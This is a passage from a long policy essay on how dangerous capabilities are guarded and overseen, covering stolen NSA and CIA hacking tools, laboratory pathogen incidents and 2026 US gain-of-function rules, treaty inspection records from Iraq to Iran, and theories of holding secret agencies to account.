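The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a dual mandate to spy on foreign communications and help protect American ones. When its staff discover a flaw in common software, they can tell the manufacturer, who will repair it, or keep it secret and use it for spying. But a flaw that lets the NSA into a foreign ministry also leaves American hospitals open to attack.

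In August 2016 a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The most damaging release came in April 2017. On 12 May, attackers used one of the tools released that month to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded money to unlock them. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya, which they attributed to Russia's military, used the same tool among others. It started in Ukraine on 27 June and spread to companies around the world. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion.

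Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry had disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts in England, and estimated that they had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. It also found that the trusts could have protected themselves. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but the affected organisations were using unpatched computers.

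Several parties therefore share the blame. Without the theft, the attackers would have lacked a very effective tool, though they might have found another. Better maintenance would have prevented much of the harm. No public inquiry has established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, went to prison for taking home an enormous quantity of secret files, but prosecutors never publicly connected him to the leak.

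A thief can steal a file, unlike a vial, by copying it and leaving the original in place. The CIA learned of such a theft in 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing details of the CIA's hacking tools. An internal inquiry found that the agency's hackers had concentrated on building cyber weapons and neglected to secure them. Staff shared passwords, and there were few controls on who could copy files. The inquiry also found that the CIA might never have discovered the theft if the thief had secretly given the tools to a hostile state.

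### The missing denominator

These incidents alone don't show that guarded sites are dangerous, because they give only the number of failures. To get a failure rate, somebody would have to divide that number by the total years of operation across all sites, including the years when nothing happened.

Suppose guarded sites had five serious incidents in twenty years. To judge whether guarding helped, we need to know how many sites there were and how often the same materials would have caused incidents in ordinary buildings. With 50 sites, the rate is one incident per 200 site-years, and with 500 it is one per 2,000. If ordinary buildings would have had one incident per 100 site-years, guarding halved the risk with 50 sites and cut it by 95 per cent with 500. If they would have had only one per 1,000 site-years, perhaps because scattered stocks were smaller and attracted fewer thieves, guarding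 raised the risk fivefold with 50 sites and halved it with 500.

For pathogens, even the number of sites is uncertain. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had, after a rapid expansion that the anthrax letters had helped cause. The molecular biologist Alina Chan counts at least 53 laboratories of the highest biosafety level in 22 countries, up from at least 13 in 1999. Her figures appeared in a New York Times essay, as described in *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, an article in The Defender, an anti-vaccine group's news site. With about four times as many laboratories, accidents could become more common even if each laboratory were safer.

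The count of incidents is incomplete too. Chan cites a review in *The Lancet Microbe* that found about 300 laboratory workers infected by the pathogens they studied between 2000 and 2021, and she thinks the true number is higher because reporting is voluntary. Several of the best-known failures, including the CDC's anthrax incident, were discovered by accident. In July 2014, workers clearing a storeroom on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington found six vials of smallpox virus, which by international agreement only two laboratories in the world should have had. The vials had probably been there since the 1950s, and any count of incidents made before they were found would have missed them.

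The Covid-19 pandemic is the worst event that might belong on the list. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan and others think it came from animals, and the evidence has not settled the dispute. Including the pandemic would raise the death toll from a handful to many millions.

Records are better for American organisations that hold the most dangerous pathogens, which must register with the federal government and report any loss or possible exposure. In the late 2010s about 250 organisations sent in roughly 200 reports of possible releases or exposures a year, a little under one per organisation. Nearly all involved somebody inside the laboratory and caused no illness. There is no matching figure for laboratories outside the scheme, so the records can show whether registered laboratories are improving but not whether registration made them safer.

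Secured government sites may also look worse than they are because inspectors investigate their failures. An inspector general can demand documents from a uranium plant and publish the findings. A private company that had the same break-in might repair the fence without disclosing what happened.

The incidents still show that the agency's own risk, *a* in the simple model of total risk, is above zero even at sites with armed guards, vetted staff and written procedures, but they don't show how large it is. How likely such incidents are to lead to a catastrophe is also very uncertain, since a site that loses vials harmlessly every year may be one accident away from an epidemic, or may handle nothing that could cause one.

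### Who should approve dangerous pathogen research

Most reforms after these incidents changed how one site or service worked, but American legislators are considering something closer to a new protection agency. NIH, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, also judges whether the projects it might fund are too risky, a conflict of interest like Defra's at Pirbright. In *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (2026), Robert Redfield, a former director of the CDC, and his co-author Moffit argue that an independent commission should make the final decision on risky projects.

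The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill from senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, would create such a body, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. According to The Lobby News' *Risky Research Review Act*, the board would be an independent agency that reviews proposals for research that someone could misuse to threaten the public, or that could make certain pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease. PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act* says the board would have binding power to allow federally funded work, pause it or require changes.

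A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2025. By mid-2026 it was on the Senate's calendar, but the full Senate had not voted on it, and the House version had not advanced past introduction.

The board would license the use of public money and hold no dangerous material itself, so it would bring few of the temptations that come with a stockpile. But it would do little about most of the incidents above. Ivins could open his flask without a new grant, and a review of research proposals would not have found the leaking drain or the broken camera. The board would be useful against a different danger, in which scientists deliberately create a pathogen worse than any in nature and their funder has reasons to approve.

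#### The rules in late 2026

While the bill was pending, the White House acted on its own authority. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or vaccines, and recreating an extinct germ. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of named pathogens, whereas this policy covers any biological agent.

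Research that might produce such an outcome, but probably won't, can still get money after review:

- The lead scientist decides whether a project may fall within the definition, and confirms the answer in writing.
- If it may, a committee at the scientist's institution helps to assess the risks and benefits and writes a plan for limiting the risks.
- A single national review body, which should normally take no more than 90 days, makes a recommendation to the agency that would pay.
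- If funded work unexpectedly turns out to meet the definition, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

The new review body is less independent than the board in the bill. The policy calls it an "independent third-party review body" and forbids conflicts of interest among its members, but the funding agencies set it up, and its recommendations inform their decisions. Agencies can also request a faster review, within 30 days, for research that is critical to national security. This may be reasonable in an emergency, but it also allows faster review of the government's own biodefence projects, which the anthrax letters give reason to examine carefully.

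Most projects will reach the review body only if a scientist or a funding agency identifies them as risky. To discourage scientists from staying silent, the body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project carries no such risk, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Random audits worked well in Gujarat, where they were certain to happen and engineers could measure the smoke. The review body's audits, however, are optional, and two honest biologists could disagree about whether an experiment has a "substantial risk" of making a virus spread more easily.

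Some scientists who have long wanted tighter rules share this worry. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch told reporters that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language article. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general. The article also reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If the rules stop many such projects, they will delay some of the antidotes that Tabarrok worried about, for little gain in safety.

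The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for creating the review body and 17 November for issuing guidance to research institutions, although another passage gives departments until January 2027 to issue their own guidance. The suspension continues until the guidance and the review system exist. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page confirms that the projects NIH had already identified remain paused.

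Privately funded research is the largest gap. Universities that take federal money must report any risky work they do with other money, but a company that takes none can carry on. According to the policy, stopping all such research would need a new law.

A separate proposal could improve the records of accidents. NIH's biosafety guidelines now cover only research with genetically engineered material, but a draft published in August 2026, open for comment until 19 October, would extend them to natural pathogens that infect people. According to NIH's summary (2026), institutions would have to report every confirmed or possible laboratory infection, every release that might endanger the community, and every incident in laboratories at the two highest biosafety levels. The duty would apply only to institutions that NIH supports, so accidents at private or military laboratories without NIH funding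 could go uncounted.

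## Weapons technologies with and without an international inspectorate

National rules don't bind other countries, and a government that wants a germ weapon can exempt its own laboratories from them. Most states have therefore also joined treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. International inspectors check compliance with the nuclear and chemical treaties, but the biological treaty has no inspectors. None of the treaties gives an international body custody of the weapons, so their records are the best available evidence of how well inspection works without international custody.

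### How each treaty detects cheating

*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper from the nuclear-risk research group NTI, says that a treaty of this kind needs somebody who can detect a significant violation in time and respond to it.

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for a much weaker nuclear body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957 and which some campaigners now want to copy for AI. *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (Brown, 2012) traces it to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. Its secretariat both helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they aren't diverting it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, all members except the five that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise not to acquire one and open their nuclear material to inspection.

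The IAEA's basic method resembles bookkeeping. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count it, attach seals and cameras, and take samples. They look for losses of roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which the IAEA puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If that much disappears, the IAEA aims to notice within a month, because a state could turn it into a bomb core within weeks. Because this method relies on what the state declares, it does not cover material at a secret plant.

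The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with about 500 staff. Members declare their weapons and many of their chemical factories. Inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and visit the factories, since some chemicals have both civilian and military uses. An ingredient of ballpoint ink, for example, can also be used to make mustard gas.

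The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which any member can demand a visit to any site in another member's territory. The accused state may hide unrelated secrets but can't refuse the visit. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours, can stop it. This is formally a stronger power than the IAEA has, but no member has ever used it. A government that demanded an inspection might have to reveal its intelligence, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect a challenge in return.

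The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a support office of about four people and no inspectors. Members are supposed to send in a yearly form about their laboratories, but many don't, and nobody checks the forms that arrive. Negotiators spent years on an inspection scheme, but it collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected it. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose trade secrets and defensive research.

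Cheating is harder to detect with biological weapons than with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can keep accounts of plutonium because the amount stays the same unless somebody adds or removes some. Germs multiply, so a laboratory can destroy its stock before inspectors arrive and regrow it later from a single hidden vial. The equipment for making vaccines can also make biological weapons.

### Who decides on the response

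Inspectors report violations but don't punish them. At the IAEA, a board of 35 governments decides whether a state has broken its obligations and can refer it to the UN Security Council. The OPCW's members can suspend a state's rights in the organisation and refer serious cases to the UN. A member of the biological treaty that suspects another of a violation has to complain to the Security Council directly. Serious cases under all three treaties can therefore reach the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto, as Baruch had wanted to avoid.

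Inspectors detected North Korea's cheating about fourteen years before it tested a bomb. That left plenty of time to act, but other governments could not agree on a response that worked. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples of North Korean plutonium and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council in 1993. After a decade of deals and disputes, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

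Without inspectors, governments can't settle the facts. In 2022 Russia formally complained under the Biological Weapons Convention that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine. Western governments called the claim baseless. When Russia asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, only Russia and China voted in favour, with three members against and ten abstaining. The convention had no neutral staff who could have visited the laboratories and reported what was there.

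### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council forced it to accept far more intrusive inspections, which uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the regular inspections had not covered.

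One of Iraq's methods separated uranium with powerful magnets. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann says in his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, that other countries missed this programme largely because it used imported equipment so simple that governments often didn't control it. This is what the consultants worried about in 1946, that inspectors might miss a kind of factory they weren't expecting.

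The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional further agreement. A state that signs has to declare much more, including mines and equipment factories, and inspectors can visit undeclared places and test the dust for traces of uranium. An expert in Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* credits the protocol with making inspectors more effective. But a government that plans to cheat can decline to sign it.

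Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported no evidence that it had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003, and their own search teams later found no revived programme either. The inspectors had been more accurate than the invading governments, but they had no power to stop the invasion.

Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, is more pessimistic about detection, and writes that the IAEA itself caught only North Korea among the cases he considers. That is a poor record, though it leaves out any government that decided not to cheat because it expected to be caught.

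### Destroyed stockpiles and chemical attacks

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons at a plant in Kentucky. By then, treaty members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, with OPCW inspectors watching. Nothing comparable has happened with nuclear weapons. The inspectors don't deserve all the credit, since the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons. But each country had good reason to want proof that the other was doing so.

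Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had taken them all out of the country by June 2014. But the government had not declared everything. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and a few weeks later Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

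The OPCW's members partly got around the veto by voting in 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. These measures did little to hurt President Assad. After he fell in December 2024, the OPCW reported that Syria might have more than 100 sites connected with chemical weapons, compared with the 26 he had declared.

Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals was still worthwhile, because Syrian forces could no longer use them. Many of the later attacks used chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that is much less deadly than sarin. Inspection seems to have reduced the danger without ending it. Russia is a similar case. It finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the next year somebody used a small amount of a Soviet-designed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. A few grams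 of nerve agent are far easier to hide than thousands of tonnes.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then broke it. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed germ weapons alongside military laboratories. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

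In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to inspect the site, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, led a team to the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The team found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

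Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed to the West how large Biopreparat was. American and British experts then pressed for visits and saw four sites in January 1991. The staff had cleaned up and were obstructive, but the visitors still noticed chambers for testing explosions, which are hard to explain in a vaccine institute. An inspectorate might therefore have caught a programme of this size years earlier, but it would have needed to know where to look, which the 1991 visitors had learned from Pasechnik.

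The number of known attacks is a misleading way to compare the treaties. Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly despite the inspectors, while no state has clearly used germs in war since 1975, when the treaty without inspectors took effect. The most likely reason is that germs are slow and hard to control on a battlefield. They are also easier to use secretly, so the count may be too low.

### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevents weapons programmes

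Only North Korea has left the NPT, and CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* says that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This record is weaker evidence that the treaty works than it may seem, because countries that never wanted a bomb had little to lose by joining, a problem researchers call selection.

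A treaty can appear to reduce risk when it has no effect, because countries interested in a bomb may be less likely to join. Suppose 10 countries out of 100 are interested in a bomb, and half of those 10 start a weapons programme whether or not they join a treaty. The other 90 never do. If 88 of the uninterested countries and 4 of the interested ones join, the members will start 2 programmes among 92 countries, or about 2 per cent, while the outsiders will start 3 among 8, or nearly 38 per cent. The treaty would appear to cut the risk by 94 per cent.

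Comparing members with non-members can also understate the treaty's effect. A government that wants a bomb may join to get foreign technology and avoid suspicion, which makes membership look worse than it is. And if the treaty reassures non-members that their neighbours won't arm, it may prevent programmes among them too, which the comparison would miss.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for selection by using each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate its willingness to make such commitments. After this adjustment, NPT members were still less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons. The correction is sensible but incomplete, because a country that readily joins treaties may also be interested in a bomb. Sweden, for instance, seriously considered building one.

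Fuhrmann and Lupu also listed thirteen statistical studies of the treaty's effect on proliferation. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The article discusses whether statistics can answer the question at all. Nearly every country has joined, and the main exceptions, India, Pakistan and Israel, are unusual in many ways besides not being members. The treaty probably helps, but the evidence for this comes more from what governments said and did when they gave up their programmes than from regressions.

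### Civilian help and weapons programmes

The IAEA's promotional work raises a different worry, that peaceful help may teach countries how to build bombs. Fuhrmann (2009) tested this in *Spreading Temptation*, using more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to begin weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists.

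He gives some examples in his dissertation. A Canadian research reactor and American heavy water contributed to India's first nuclear test in 1974, and the Soviet Union is thought to have trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists. Selection complicates this result too, because a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a research reactor.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received technical aid from the IAEA itself on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel. If the aid is partly responsible, the IAEA has been adding to the risk its inspectors are supposed to reduce. This is the clearest sign that the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate has an international counterpart. Roberts adds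 that it isn't clear which of the IAEA's goals should come first. Much of the agency's aid, however, goes to medicine, farming and water supplies, which is much less worrying than teaching engineers to handle plutonium.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) reached a more reassuring conclusion about power stations. He treated each country in each year from 1954 to 2000 as one observation and measured how often a weapons programme began the following year. The numbers of new programmes below are calculated from his percentages.

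| | Observations | New weapons programmes | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with a working power reactor started weapons programmes slightly less often than countries without one. Including reactors under construction reversed the result, and neither difference was statistically significant. Miller then ran nine models with different controls, such as wealth, industry, alliances and military disputes. In seven of them, nuclear energy was associated with fewer weapons programmes, but none of the nine estimates was clearly different from zero.

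These results rest on fifteen new programmes, of which only Argentina's began in a country with a working power reactor. One more such programme would have doubled the rate in the first row to 0.34 per cent, above the rate in the second. Miller accepts that his tests have limited statistical power. His simpler evidence is more persuasive. He lists 28 countries that built, inherited or at least began building power reactors and did not pursue a bomb between 1945 and 2009.

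Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, including ones for research and training, and more than twenty countries in his data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Miller argues that a country with a real power programme has more to lose and is easier to watch, since it has visible sites, foreign suppliers and inspectors. Since 1978 the United States has required countries importing its nuclear technology to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, and the other main suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons.

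If Miller's explanation is correct, inspection works best when the inspected country wants something that others can withhold. It works much less well on a country that can make its own fuel or already faces heavy sanctions.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing for years to explain undeclared nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors have never seen the plant and still don't know exactly where it is.

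The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes what happened next. American forces struck three nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared that agreement over on 20 November. That day the IAEA's board had told Iran to account for its uranium "without delay", by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to Radio Farda.

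Iran's nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, and inspectors have since been able to work only at the Bushehr power station. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in twenty years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to an IAEA estimate reported in Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. Without inspections, nobody outside Iran can confirm how much survives or where it is. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a single bomb's worth within a month, but it has been unable to track this stockpile for about eighteen months.

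The IAEA says it can't rule out that Iran has diverted some of the material. That is not evidence of diversion, and Iran denies wanting a bomb. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that there were no signs that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites.

Governments disagree about whether inspections or an end to attacks should come first. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded immediate access for inspectors and said that no country can suspend its inspections unilaterally. The day before, Iran, Russia and China had declared that full inspections depend on an end to attacks and threats, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Iran's position is self-serving, but inspectors can't safely count uranium in tunnels that may be bombed,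 and an attacker could use a list of the surviving stores to choose targets.

### What inspectors without custody can and can't do

The IAEA and the OPCW have avoided most of the dangers that critics expect from a strong agency, because neither has a police force or a stockpile of weapons material to misuse. The closest thing to such a stockpile is a uranium reserve in Kazakhstan, which the IAEA has owned since 2019 for members whose fuel supply fails, but this uranium is not enriched enough for a bomb.

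But the inspectors' access and files have attracted spies. In the 1990s American intelligence services used the UN commission inspecting Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government, according to press reports in 1999 that American officials partly confirmed. This gave Iraq a good argument against cooperating. The commission's successor put its inspectors on the UN payroll instead of borrowing them from governments. In 2018 Dutch officials expelled four Russian military intelligence officers caught trying to hack the OPCW's network from a nearby car park.

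These abuses damaged inspection, but none came close to causing a catastrophe. The drawback of keeping this risk low is that inspectors depend on the host country to let them in and on other governments to act. If an international agency had owned Iran's enriched uranium and kept it abroad, Iran could not have hidden it in June 2025. If the agency had kept it inside Iran, the government could still have seized it, but the seizure would have been obvious at once.

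Iran and the countries that already have bombs would almost certainly never have accepted such an agency. In practice, the choice has usually been between inspection and nothing. One compromise is to move the material to another country instead of an agency. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, which already had thousands of nuclear weapons and so gained no new power from holding it.

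The case for inspectors is weaker in biology, because counting stockpiles is of little use and a visit to a defensive laboratory might reveal something worth stealing. Still, a few days of visits in 1991 produced useful evidence against Biopreparat. A small biological inspectorate would probably miss a secret programme in a single room, but it would make one with tens of thousands of employees much harder to hide.

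## How agencies are held to account, and designs that could help

The IAEA's inspectors report to a board of governments, which argue openly about the findings. A national agency that works in secret usually answers to a few legislators and judges, who get most of their information about its work from the agency itself.

Bovens defines accountability as requiring a forum that can question the agency, judge its answers and impose consequences. Secrecy limits who can question the agency. Judging its answers requires expertise in subjects such as reactors or viruses, and many people who have it work for the agency or depend on its grants. The forum can't judge the agency by its results instead, as a school's governors can with exam grades, because the agency's successes are hard to see.

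Consequences may also come too late. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, point out that accountability always operates after the fact, whereas checks and balances stop an action beforehand by requiring someone else's consent. In the US Constitution, impeachment is a form of accountability and the president's veto is a check. Fear of punishment can still make officials careful, but it works poorly if the harm takes thirty years to appear or kills the people who would have punished them. An agency that loses a vial can answer to a committee afterwards, but someone outside the agency needs the power to block an experiment that might start a pandemic.

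### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compared two ways for legislators to oversee an agency. In a "police patrol", they check some of the agency's work themselves, through hearings, audits or visits. With "fire alarms", they give citizens and interest groups the means to find out what the agency is doing, complain and sue, then wait for complaints.

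McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was sensible, not lazy, to rely on alarms, because on patrol it would spend most of its time on decisions nobody objects to, while a complaint leads it straight to a problem that some voter wants fixed. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) also reports that Congress has tended to favour alarms and avoid patrols. It cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who argued that oversight takes time and effort and wins few votes.

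Oversight that relies on complaints works only if somebody knows about the harm and thinks it worthwhile to complain. Even a small inconvenience can put people off. *Going the Extra Mile* (2020) studied what happened when Chicago suddenly moved the office that handled complaints against its police, and found that the time it took to complain deterred civilians.

Secrecy removes most alarms. People who live beside a dirty factory can smell the smoke, but someone whose emails an agency has read will probably never find out. When the danger is a catastrophe, there may be no victims until it happens. That leaves the agency's own staff to raise the alarm, and they can go to prison if they complain to the wrong person.

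Legislators therefore need to patrol secret agencies more than others, but they seem to do it less. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Amy Zegart counted the hearings of fifteen congressional committees in five sample years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees came last in all but one of those years. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Hearings are a crude measure, because staff do much of their checking by telephone and email. But most of the eighty or so officials, legislators and staff Zegart interviewed also thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

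Zegart blames incentives more than secrecy alone. A senator from Iowa has to learn about farming to get re-elected, and farm groups will gladly teach her. No state has a comparable bloc of voters who care about intelligence, and members of the intelligence committees can't tell voters much about their work. Only 2 of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had worked in an intelligence agency. The House limited members to four terms on its committee, and the Senate had a similar limit until 2005. A former chairman of the Senate committee said that learning the basics usually took up half of a member's eight years.

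Senator Jay Rockefeller faced both problems in July 2003, when the White House briefed him on a secret programme of wiretapping without warrants. He could not discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate what he had heard, and put a copy of the letter in a safe. The public learned of the programme from the New York Times more than two years later.

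### Forums that neglect their task

In *Predicting Public Sector Accountability*, Schillemans and Busuioc (2015) reviewed research in which the ministers, parliaments or boards that agencies answered to often took little interest in overseeing them, while the agencies were sometimes keen to explain themselves even when no rule required it. They call this "forum drift", the forum being the body an agency answers to. Most theories of oversight assume instead that agencies try to hide things from a forum that wants to find them.

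In 1956 US Senator Leverett Saltonstall, one of the few legislators who oversaw the CIA, told his colleagues that CIA officials were willing to talk. He said that he and other senators were reluctant to ask, because they might learn things they would rather not know.

Adding oversight bodies may not help, because when several committees share responsibility for an agency, each can leave the hard work to the others, as the pairs of volunteers did when they watched the simulated chemical plant in Berlin. The 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees of Congress. It recommended one main committee in each chamber.

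#### International bodies

Grant and Keohane distinguish two ideas of accountability, which they think people confuse when they say, as they often do, that international organisations answer to nobody. On the "delegation" view, an organisation should answer to whoever gave it its powers, and on the "participation" view it should answer to the people its decisions affect. The World Bank's officials answer to governments, so it does well by the first standard, but it does badly by the second because poor people who live with its projects have little say. Grant and Keohane conclude that international organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states.

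States that delegate power to an agency can keep strong control over it, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons shows. In April 2002 its members dismissed the director-general, José Bustani, at the request of the United States, which accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which might have led to inspections and weakened the case for war. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get the job back.

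A world agency might therefore be less likely to escape control than critics fear, and more likely to obey its most powerful member. *The scope of accountability of international organisations* likewise argues that power, institutional design and public attention affect which kinds of accountability an organisation can provide, and that these kinds may conflict.

### What the Church Committee found

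In January 1975 the US Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the country's intelligence agencies. Its staff interviewed about 800 people, and it published its main findings in April 1976. The agencies had told presidents and Congress that secret powers were necessary to protect the country from communism, and had used them on a great many Americans:

- The CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973.
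- The National Security Agency and its predecessors obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies.
- The FBI tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation, and in 1964 sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.
- At one point, the FBI had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

The committee also found a small breach that matters more for catastrophic risk. In 1969 President Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's biological weapons, and in 1970 he extended the order to toxins. A CIA scientist nevertheless kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, in a laboratory vault. The committee found no written order from the CIA's leaders to destroy it. The toxin stayed there for five years, until an internal search found it in 1975. Nobody used it, but the agency had disobeyed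 a presidential order about a biological weapon without any of its overseers noticing.

The bodies responsible for overseeing the FBI and CIA did not discover the agencies' main abuses. In 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed them to newspapers, and in December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War. The abuses did eventually come to light, but only because people broke the law or leaked secrets, and by then some had gone on for twenty years.

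Congress responded by setting up permanent oversight. The Senate created an intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get a warrant from a special court that meets in secret before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes.

### Improper searches under Section 702

The court's later work gives unusually good figures on how a secret agency behaves under regular supervision. Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance law in 2008, lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Many of those foreigners write to Americans, so the collection contains Americans' messages too. The FBI can search part of it for an American's name if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence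 of a crime. The court approves the rules each year, and Justice Department lawyers check samples of the searches and report violations to the court.

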